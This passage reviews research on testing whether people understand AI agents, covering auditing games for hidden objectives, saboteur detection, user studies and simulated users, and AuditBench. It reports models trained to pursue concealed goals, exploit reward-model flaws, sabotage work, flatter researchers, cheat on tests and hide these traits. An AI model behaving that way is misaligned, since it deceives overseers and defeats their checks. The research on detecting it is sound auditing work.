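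Three of the four teams uncovered the concealed objective, so people can do this for at least one model, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to show which tools or explanations help. A researcher would need about 55 teams with a tool and 55 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 50% to 75%.

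Anthropic, the AI company behind the test, considers it close to impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics, according to its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The same people also can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Anthropic had AI agents investigate the model instead. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. These agents sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so their success rates are not estimates of how well people would do.

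Using only one model is as serious a limitation as using few teams. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave a different language model the same planted objective. Some techniques that had produced useful clues about the first model failed on the second. An explanation method that reveals an objective in one model may therefore miss the same objective in another.

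The researchers also checked that the model had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits. They left five of the reward-model flaws out of the later stages of training, and the model exploited those flaws too. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this tests whether the intended goal guides the model's behaviour in new cases.

A test with one model and one hidden objective cannot measure false alarms, because an auditor who suspects every model will always be right. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, avoided this problem by mixing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two that were not. One human auditor, assisted by an automated one, had two hours to estimate the probability that each model was a saboteur.

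The human auditor gave all three saboteurs a probability above 97% and both of the other models a probability below 50%. Someone guessing yes or no at random for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average. The auditor's estimates have a Brier score of about 0.10 at worst, compared with 0.24 for someone who gave every model a 60% chance, the true share of saboteurs. The automated auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, so the human contribution was essential. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to catch. The human auditor was also a researcher who does this work for Anthropic, so other people might do worse even on these models.

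## Testing whether people know an agent's abilities and limits

Anyone deciding when to use an agent needs to know its abilities as well as its goal, because a person can know exactly what an agent is trying to do and still be wrong about whether it will succeed. For example, two delivery robots may both aim to reach the door without hitting anything, but only one may stay upright on a wet floor. Goal misgeneralization is the reverse case, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

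### Four tasks

Researchers can test this knowledge with four kinds of task:

| Task | What the participant does | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | Says how likely the agent is to succeed on a new case | Compare the forecast with what happens when the agent runs |
| Fault finding | Names what made the agent fail | Check the answer against a fault the researcher planted |
| Agent selection | Decides which agent to send to which task | Compare the chosen agents' success rate with that of the best choice |
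| Team task | Works with the agent and decides when to use it | Record the team's result and when the participant used the agent |

Asking people to predict whether an agent will fail is the simplest test, but the form of the question matters. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people predicted whether a robot would succeed at a new task from information such as its past success rates. The researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success and every other answer as a prediction of failure. This counts undecided people as predicting failure and ignores how sure anyone was. Asking people for the probability of success avoids both problems.

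One participant said they would base such a forecast on the robot's past results only if the old task was similar enough to the new one, and would otherwise rely on "gut" feeling. A good explanation should therefore help people judge which differences between tasks affect the agent's performance.

### Forecasts for familiar and new maps

Suppose participants watch an agent on some maps, then forecast its success on more maps of the same kind and on maps of a new kind. The agent succeeds 90% of the time on familiar maps and 40% of the time on new ones. On a new map, someone who gives it a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Their expected score is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81, or 0.49. The table compares four people, with lower scores being better:

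| Forecast for familiar maps | Forecast for new maps | Score on familiar maps | Score on new maps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.290 |
| 65% | 65% | 0.153 | 0.303 | 0.228 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.190 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.165 |

The first person scores the same as the last, who knows the agent's success rates exactly, when the test uses only familiar maps. Their scores differ only when it includes new maps. The second person is right about the agent's average over the whole test but can't tell the two kinds of map apart. The third exaggerates the difference between the two kinds but still scores better than the second.

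A yes/no question would make the differences harder to see. Someone who knows the agent perfectly would say "yes" for familiar maps and "no" for new ones and be right 75% of the time, while someone who always says "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

Luck also matters if the agent runs only once on each map. With three new maps, there is a 35% chance that the agent succeeds on at least two, which would give the person who said 90% a better score than the person who said 40%. With ten new maps, the chance of such a reversal is about 5%. The researcher can reduce this noise by running the agent many times on each map and comparing the forecasts with its success rate.

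Test conditions should be new to the participant, and some should be unlike the agent's training, because agents often fail in surprising ways under unfamiliar conditions. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that regularly finished all or most of the first level of Amidar and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. When they removed some or all of the enemies, its score fell sharply. Someone who had watched the agent dodge would expect it to do better with nothing to dodge. A test confined to ordinary play would not expose that mistake.

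### Finding the cause of a failure

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could work out why an agent had failed. Their agents made coffee in a small game world, following invented recipes with ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on common sense.

The agents learned partly from a world model, a neural network that predicts how the world will change after an action. Singh and colleagues added a second network that works backwards from an action the user would have preferred and the situation it would have led to. This network generates a picture of how the world should have looked beforehand for the agent to choose that action.

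The researchers removed, moved or obstructed an object in each of four scenarios, and the agent failed to make the coffee properly. All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture. Participants then named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

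| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. The last scenario was the hardest, perhaps because people didn't suspect an object that the recipe didn't require. Only one of the 33 people without generated pictures got it right. Common sense doesn't help much with a weakness like this, so an explanation is especially valuable.

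However, participants may have been able to do well on the test without learning how the agent makes decisions. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single unchanging environment so that it would fail when something changed. A picture of what the agent expected would therefore tend to show that environment before the change, and participants could compare it with the snapshot to spot the difference. A control group that saw an ordinary picture of the original environment would show whether the generated pictures added anything.

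People with the generated pictures also reported significantly less mental effort and took about as long per scenario (3.6 vs. 3.7 minutes). They reported significantly more trust (p ≈ .034), which is harder to interpret. If they were rating the agent, they trusted it more after watching it fail all four times. But at least one questionnaire item referred to "the tool", so some people may have been rating the error reports, which had helped them.

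Singh and colleagues suggest that such explanations could help people change the environment so that the agent succeeds. They didn't test this, but it would be a good next step. Participants could put an object back or clear a path, and the researcher could then run the agent to see whether it succeeds.

### Choosing between agents

In agent selection, the right choice can depend on the task. If agent A does better on open maps and agent B does better in mazes, people get better results by using each agent on the maps that suit it than by using one agent for everything. Similarly, people do better when they follow advice only where it is better than their own judgment than when they always follow it.

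Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, used a simpler version, in which participants picked the safer of two agents. The agents had to steer to a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced them to take bad actions. One agent had no protection, and the other had one of three safety patches. Participants saw one of three explanations:

- estimates of future reward and risk at particular moments
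- a diagram that summarized the agent's whole strategy
- the same kind of diagram with the estimates added

Three patches and three explanations made nine conditions, with 30 people in each. Besides picking the safer agent, participants predicted what each agent would do in a risky state, said why it had acted as it did, and predicted whether it would reach the goal safely. The table shows average accuracy on these three questions:

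| Explanation | Unprotected agent | Patched agent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Diagram alone | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Diagram with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but it tied with the plain diagram for unprotected agents. For patched agents, it led by 3.7 points, with a margin of error of at least 7 points. The paper also reports 40.2% accuracy with the plain diagram for one of the patches, which is inconsistent with the average in its table. Accuracy was 80% and 73.3% for the other two patches, so if the average is right, it must have been about 67.8% for this one.

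The share of people who picked the safer agent ranged from 40% to 93% across conditions. It averaged 70% with the estimates, 84% with the plain diagram and 81% with the combination. People's confidence poorly reflected their accuracy, as about 53% reported high confidence in the condition where only 40% chose correctly, compared with 45% in another where 90% did.

Every group received an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done after just watching the agents. All participants saw videos of an agent failing without protection and succeeding with it. Shefin and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams also let people see the final outcome, so someone could pick the safer agent by remembering which one crashed. A better test would show the agents in some situations and ask which would be safer in others.

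### Working alongside an agent

Druce and colleagues used a team task in their work for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Participants played waves of a small StarCraft II game in which two groups of marines defended a base. Participants could control both groups or hand one to an AI.

The researchers planted rules that made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the AI stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy.

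The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, and many began with badly wrong mental models of the AI. Some saw a few failures, decided that the AI was "terrible" and were reluctant to use it. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many gave the AI human motives, such as being scared of big enemies, when it was following a simple rule such as attacking the nearest one.

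These beliefs were hard to change. The researchers introduced each part of the explanation display, had participants read explanations aloud and say what they meant, and showed contrasting examples of good and bad play. Afterwards, participants had more accurate mental models, made better choices about when to use the AI and performed better. Some moved their own marines to draw enemies out of the quarter of the map where the AI would fail. Because the explanations came with careful teaching, these results may not hold for people who receive the explanations alone. Practice may also have contributed, since the stage with explanations came last, although Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

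A team's score alone doesn't show whether a person understands the agent. Suppose a player scores 200 points per wave alone, 260 with the AI when it works, and 140 with the AI when it fails. If the AI fails in a third of the waves, the player averages 220 points by always using it and 240 by using it only when it works. But a stronger player who scores 240 alone can get the same average without using the AI or knowing anything about it.

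Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring how well each person plays alone and recording when they use the AI. The first player uses it in every wave where it would work and in no others, while the second never uses it. As a further check, researchers could ask participants to predict the AI's performance before each wave.

### From one answer to the next

Users of a language model also have to guess what it can do from the little they have seen. Steyvers and colleagues had people judge answers a model had already given. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) instead studied how people judge from one answer whether a model can answer other questions.

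Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs where it would, and used more of those. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People seem to doubt that an agent can answer harder questions after it gets an easy one wrong, but a right answer to an easy question gives them little reason to change their estimate for harder ones.

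When people use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another, they are often wrong, because questions that are harder for people aren't always harder for the model. In one example, Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identical problem. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second problem right.

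Vafa and colleagues show that such mistakes can make a more capable model less accurate in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might give the first model only arithmetic questions and the second questions in all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model answers all 100 correctly and the second answers 200 of 300 correctly. The second gives more right answers but also 100 wrong ones, so which model serves the user better depends on how harmful an error is.

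The researchers then compared eight language models, including GPT-4, the most capable. They scored how well people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, matched each model's answers. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers counted equally and worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. But with the 99-fold weighting, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, a spread that could easily be due to chance. At that weight, the score depends almost entirely on how strongly people expect a model to succeed on the questions it gets wrong, and that expectation averaged a little over 60% for every model.

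These models are now old, and people may have learned more about what language models can do. The method is still useful for testing explanations. Researchers could show an explanation with the first answer and measure whether it brings people's expectations for the second question closer to the model's real performance.

### Telling people about a model's limits

Developers could also tell users where a system is likely to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK and an image classifier that looked for skin cancer. Before the task, one group saw no example predictions, while three others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that small changes to an image, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction.

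Participants then saw 15 predictions, each with a cancer score, a reliability score and a heat map. They rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and benchmarks such as the classifier's accuracy on the 15 cases.

The warning did not reliably change scores on a general trust questionnaire. Compared with people who saw no examples, people who saw the warning had significantly different calibration for trust on three of six benchmarks and for estimated accuracy on four. Participants hardly distinguished between the three ratings, which had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93.

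Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but participants had little chance to learn because they never found out which predictions were right. The researchers also couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed over the 15 cases. Their evidence is therefore about changes in trust, which don't show whether people became better calibrated.

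They also report that the set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than in trust itself. They take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the classifier's performance, but the same pattern could appear even if nobody had noticed any. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, they would look perfectly calibrated on a set where the classifier was 70% accurate and 20 points off on a set where it was 50% accurate, so the set would explain all the variation in calibration.

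In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) gave people more specific information about a system's limits. Their 272 participants judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, with or without help from a model that was right on 32 of the 40 cases. One group saw the model's accuracy on similar people, such as 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%. The researchers calculated the accuracy on similar people by training a decision tree to sort cases by how often the model got them right. All participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct.

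| Information from the model | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without the model, while the two groups in between did not. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), the same team's paper on lessons for doctors, concludes that stating overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all" and that information about similar cases did help. The table doesn't establish that difference, because showing accuracy on similar people beat showing overall accuracy alone by 1.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4. The group without the model took part in a separate batch, so it may also have differed from the others. Plain confidence scores worked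 at least as well as information about similar cases, and always accepting the model's prediction would have scored 80%.

The original results point against the later article's description of information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The researchers chose the model's eight errors so that the extra information gave a useful warning on four and was falsely reassuring on the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the model's accuracy on similar people had 45% lower odds of following its wrong prediction when the figure gave a warning, but 1.9 times the odds when it was falsely reassuring. People who saw falsely reassuring confidence scores had 2.8 times the odds, though the difference between the accuracy and confidence groups was not significant. Information about a system's limits helps only to the extent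 that it separates the cases where the system fails from those where it works.

### When the answer is a long piece of work

An AI agent can now produce a complete analysis with code, charts and conclusions, so people have to judge many connected decisions at once. Researchers who use such agents often don't read all of the output. In *Atlas* (2026), 13 of 14 said they skimmed it for what seemed important, two read it from beginning to end, and seven sometimes received too much to review completely.

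Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they used a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave. They were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in for that information.

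Left to itself, the agent tended to build the stand-in from the same information it then used to make predictions. A model built this way can appear more than 90% accurate without predicting anything about who will leave. Of the 15 participants who submitted a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. None of the 11 noticed it, although four were experienced in data science.

Participants who completed more of the task tended to understand their work less well. To measure understanding, the researchers asked them what their model predicted, what information it used and whether it had this flaw. The seven people who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding could be scored (p = .015). Two designers completed the whole task but scored zero for understanding. People who took time to ask questions had less time to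 build, so a longer deadline might weaken this trade-off.

Participants who reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their finished work (ρ = 0.68), but their work was not significantly better. With only 20 participants, this result doesn't rule out a modest relationship between trust and work quality.

Participants then reviewed a different analysis without AI, in which the researchers had planted several errors. About 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who didn't use a particular tool, an exclusion stated in the text. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean even though the reported correlations, such as −0.005, were practically zero. To find that error, they had to compare the written conclusion with the numbers. A test of explanations for this kind of work could plant both kinds of error and ask people to find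 them, since a reader who catches only the first kind may still accept a conclusion that the results don't support.

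## Simulated users and shared benchmarks

An experiment comparing 20 explanation methods against a control group that sees no explanation, with 52 people per condition, would need 1,092 participants. Most studies test only a few methods, which researchers often choose because they are well known. A simulated user is a program that acts as the participant, either to replace a human experiment or to identify which explanations are worth testing on people.

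### Training a program on what participants would see

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced a method called SimEvals. The researcher chooses a dataset, a type of model to explain, and a question with a known answer, then follows three steps:

1. Generate many cases, each pairing the right answer with exactly what a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation.
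2. Train a machine-learning model, the learner, to give the right answer on some of these cases.
3. Test the learner on the rest.

The researcher repeats this for each kind of explanation and once with no explanation. If the learner does well on new cases, the material contains enough information to answer the question.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In forward simulation, the learner predicted a model's output. In the counterfactual task, it predicted whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the third, it had to detect whether a model's training data contained an error. The researchers created this error by replacing the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38.

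The human results for forward simulation came from Hase and Bansal. For each of the other tasks, 80 people recruited on MTurk, 20 per condition, practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. GAM, one of the methods, is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Learner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
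| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Counterfactual | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Data error | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

When the learner did far better with one explanation than another, people did too. Smaller gaps did not reliably predict people's results. In the counterfactual task, the learner's order for the three weaker conditions was SHAP, GAM, and no explanation. People's order was the reverse, but their scores in those conditions did not differ significantly.

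The forward simulation result is weaker support than it looks. The learner saw an explanation of each case it had to predict, so its perfect score with LIME probably reflects leakage. Hase and Bansal's students, by contrast, did not see explanations of the test cases.

### What a screen can rule out

If a capable learner can't answer the question from an explanation after plenty of practice, people probably can't either. But people may fail even when the learner succeeds. In the data-error task, the learner scored 75.9% with LIME, while people given LIME did no better than guessing. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore warn against using the learner's accuracy to predict people's.

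A learner also can't show whether an explanation misleads people. If an explanation consistently suggests the wrong answer, a learner trained on the right answers will learn to reverse it. A positive SHAP score for a feature doesn't mean that increasing the feature will raise the output, but someone could easily read it that way. People with SHAP were right 41.4% of the time in the counterfactual task, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 48%.

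A learner can fail even with a useful explanation if it has too little information to work with. In the data-error task, the learner reached 100% accuracy with SHAP when each case covered 1,000 people from the dataset, but only 63.2% when each covered one. People also have knowledge that a learner trained from scratch lacks, such as what a ghost does in Ms. Pacman. To avoid wrongly rejecting an explanation, a researcher can give the learner a positive control and add training cases until its accuracy stops rising.

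If a screen rejected 15 of the 20 methods, a human experiment on the other five and a control group would need 312 people instead of 1,092. Adding two of the rejected methods would bring the total to 416 and show whether rejecting them was a mistake.

A learner could also help interpret the Ms. Pacman experiment, in which people who saw heat maps did no better than guessing. If a learner also does no better, the maps probably contain little information about the goal. If it scores 90%, the maps contain the information but people can't extract it. Researchers would need to train the learner on several agents per goal and test it on others, because otherwise it might recognize each agent by some quirk of that agent's neural network.

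### Modelling memory and effort

A SimEvals learner doesn't forget what it has learned or skip a calculation to save time. CoXAM, the model that Bin Rawshan and colleagues built for their comparison of rules and weights, does both. It stores each fact from an explanation separately, and how easily it can recall a fact depends on the fact's activation:

A = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−0.5)) − m + noise

Here tⱼ is the number of seconds since the fact's jth use, and m is the number of details that don't match what the simulated person is trying to recall. The simulated person recalls the fact if its activation, A, exceeds a threshold. Ignoring noise and mismatches, a fact used 10, 40 and 90 seconds ago has an activation of −0.55, while one used only once, 90 seconds ago, has −2.25. With a threshold of −1, CoXAM's simulated person would recall only the first fact.

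This helps explain why rules are hard to use from memory. To follow a three-level decision tree, CoXAM has to retrieve an attribute, a threshold and a branch at each level, and then the final label. If each of these ten retrievals independently succeeded 90% of the time, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time. Someone using weights can forget a minor one and often still get the right answer.

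CoXAM also chooses between strategies that the researchers observed in interviews, such as multiplying out the weights or just noticing which attributes are high. It scores each strategy by its chance of giving the right answer, minus a penalty for each second it takes. If the penalty is 1 percentage point per second, a strategy that takes two seconds longer has to be more than 2 points more accurate to be worth using. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning on other datasets, makes the choice.

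The researchers fitted three settings to each of their 340 participants, including the recall threshold and the penalty for time. They then compared CoXAM's average accuracy with people's in 12 conditions. The correlation was .91 for forward simulation, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, and .72 for counterfactual simulation, with a typical error of 5.5 points.

These figures measure only how well CoXAM can describe people whose answers it has already used. A screening tool has to predict results for new people or a new kind of explanation, so a fairer test would fit the settings on some participants and predict the results of others who saw a different explanation.

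CoXAM also matches averages much better than individual answers. Its published fit implies that it typically gave a participant's actual forward prediction a probability of 58% to 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On the counterfactual task, CoXAM fitted better than a simple rule that people choose attributes in proportion to their importance to the AI. But that comparison, unlike the forward one, didn't penalize CoXAM for its three fitted settings. With that penalty, the two would fit about equally well.

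### Language models as readers

Language models are the easiest simulated users to set up because they can read explanations without special training. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used language models to help test the explanations that other language models gave for their own answers.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was factually correct but still gave the reader a false belief about GPT-4.

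The test starts with a language model writing several related questions for each explanation. A reader then infers how the explained model would answer each one, or says that the explanation doesn't settle it. Let C be the set of questions for which the reader can infer an answer. The researchers define two measures:

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x) = f(x)]

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C

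Here h(x) is the answer the reader infers for question x, and f(x) is the model's actual answer. The explanation "humans do not consume meat" is more general than one about Muslims alone, because readers can use it to infer answers to a wider variety of questions. It will have low precision if the model's answers don't match the inferred ones.

Precision averaged about 80% on yes/no general-knowledge questions. It had almost no correlation (about .02) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to produce explanations that people like may not make those explanations more informative. According to the 2024 conference poster for *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, human-written explanations were far more precise.

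Precision leaves out the questions that readers can't answer from an explanation, so it has the same weakness as a test with optional answers. Readers could infer an answer to about 59% of the general-knowledge questions. If they had been right on 80% of those and guessed on the rest, their overall accuracy would have been about 68%. The study also didn't compare them with readers who saw no explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

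Chen, Zhong and colleagues used human readers for the general-knowledge questions and checked whether GPT-4 could replace them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between two people. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 alone for that task, though people agreed so little with each other that matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4 can replace them.

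Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline. They asked 18 language models to make yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a real, similar case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

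normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 10 of the 30 possible points, or 33%. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy of about 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations could also mislead, and for 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly.

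Most of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, readers kept 88% to 95% of the normalized gain. A model's explanation therefore seems to draw on some information about itself that other models lack, but much of the benefit probably came from sensible reasoning about the case.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern for reasoning traces. Reading Llama-3's traces raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama-3's answers by 24 percentage points. The same traces raised its accuracy at predicting other models' answers by an average of 18 points.

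### Do people and language models read alike?

In the best direct comparison, Hong and Roth gave the counterfactual test to both people and language models. Explanations improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger language model, 31 for a weaker one, and 2 for people.

Part of the gap comes from the study's design. People saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the figures for language models average over explanations from three models. The language models could also decline to predict, so some of their improvement may have come from answering more often. But even on the questions that people answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

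Results can also depend on which model simulates the reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared GPT-5-mini with a small model trained to imitate the system being explained. Their scores broadly agreed for reasoning traces but not for explanations that named important sentences or words. Each comparison rests on only six pairs of scores, so the disagreement may be partly noise.

These differences would matter more if developers used a simulated reader's score to train models to write explanations, as both Chen, Zhong and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues suggest. A model could learn to write explanations that help other language models but not people, so the finished explanations would still need testing on people.

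### Five tasks without a human reader

Lukassen and colleagues used language models as readers throughout a study published in May 2026. A forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and SHAP scored how much each input influenced the prediction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the scores into short written explanations for 60 test weeks. The same two models then acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements across five tasks.

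In the first task, they estimated which of four ranges the forecast's error fell in. The second repeated this with a placebo group that saw explanations shuffled between weeks. In the third, they predicted whether changing the most influential inputs would raise the forecast, lower it or leave it much the same. In the fourth, they studied five earlier weeks, with or without written explanations, and then estimated the error for a new week. In the fifth, they judged whether a forecast was reliable. The researchers had sometimes replaced the household's recent usage with values that were wrong for the season.

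The table compares readers who had the written explanation with readers who had the same data without it. Confidence is on a five-point scale.

| Task | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error size | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Error size, repeated | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Error size, shuffled explanation | 45.0% | 45.8% | 3.81 | 3.90 |
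| Effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Error size after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Reliability, normal weeks | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Reliability, altered weeks | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. In the placebo test, confidence was slightly higher with real explanations (p = .002) and with shuffled ones (p = .051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. The results suggest this, but the increases were at most 0.14 points, and the one for shuffled explanations narrowly missed significance.

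The accuracy results don't establish that the explanations were useless, either. Accuracy was higher with real explanations in three of the first four tasks, and the intervals include gains large enough to be useful. The measurements were also unstable. Readers with real explanations scored 39.2% in the first task and 47.9% in the second, although the question and the information were apparently the same. That difference is larger than any gain in the table.

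The fifth task produced the clearest effect. Explanations halved the share of altered weeks that the readers caught, which Lukassen and colleagues call false reassurance. The readers called 95.0% of normal forecasts and 70.0% of altered ones reliable without explanations, and 98.3% and 85.0% with them. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 1.1, while the criterion (c) fell from −1.1 to −1.6. The readers became more willing to call any forecast reliable, but were about as good as before at telling the two kinds apart. Their accuracy would fall from 62.5% to 56.7% if half the weeks were altered, but rise from 88.5% to 90.0% if a tenth were.

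The only readers were two older language models that had also written the explanations, so the findings are hypotheses about people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the explanations would affect people even more, because fluent writing sways them easily, but the opposite is also plausible. The explanations restated SHAP scores that the models could already see and understand. People who can't interpret a list of SHAP scores might gain much more from having them in words.

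### What a shared benchmark needs

Researchers usually choose their own systems, questions and measures, so their results are hard to compare. With a shared benchmark, everyone would test their explanations on the same material. It would need five parts:

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Systems with known planted behaviour | To provide a right answer for people's beliefs about the system |
| Fixed test cases | To keep one study from getting easier questions than another |
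| A scoring rule | To count false alarms and misplaced confidence as well as correct answers |
| Baselines | To show what people achieve with no explanation, a placebo or ordinary examples |
| A subset tested on people | To check whether simulated users give the same results as real ones |

A benchmark for simulated users has to cover enough explanation methods that they are unlikely to match people's ranking by luck. A simulated user that ranked conditions at random would match it one time in six with three conditions, and one time in 40,320 with eight. The benchmark should also include people's individual answers, because a simulated user can match their averages while predicting their individual answers poorly, as CoXAM did.

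AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, has several of these parts. It contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, so there are four models for each behaviour. They checked that every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did.

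An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates each model and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. The agent makes 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used an additional model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

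A benchmark with only the easier models would have made tools that examine or alter a model's internal workings look more useful than they are. Averaged over five such tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models trained on documents. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Useful evidence also didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. One tool detected features related to programming-problem formats in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Researchers who measured only what the tool revealed would have overestimated how much it helped the agent.

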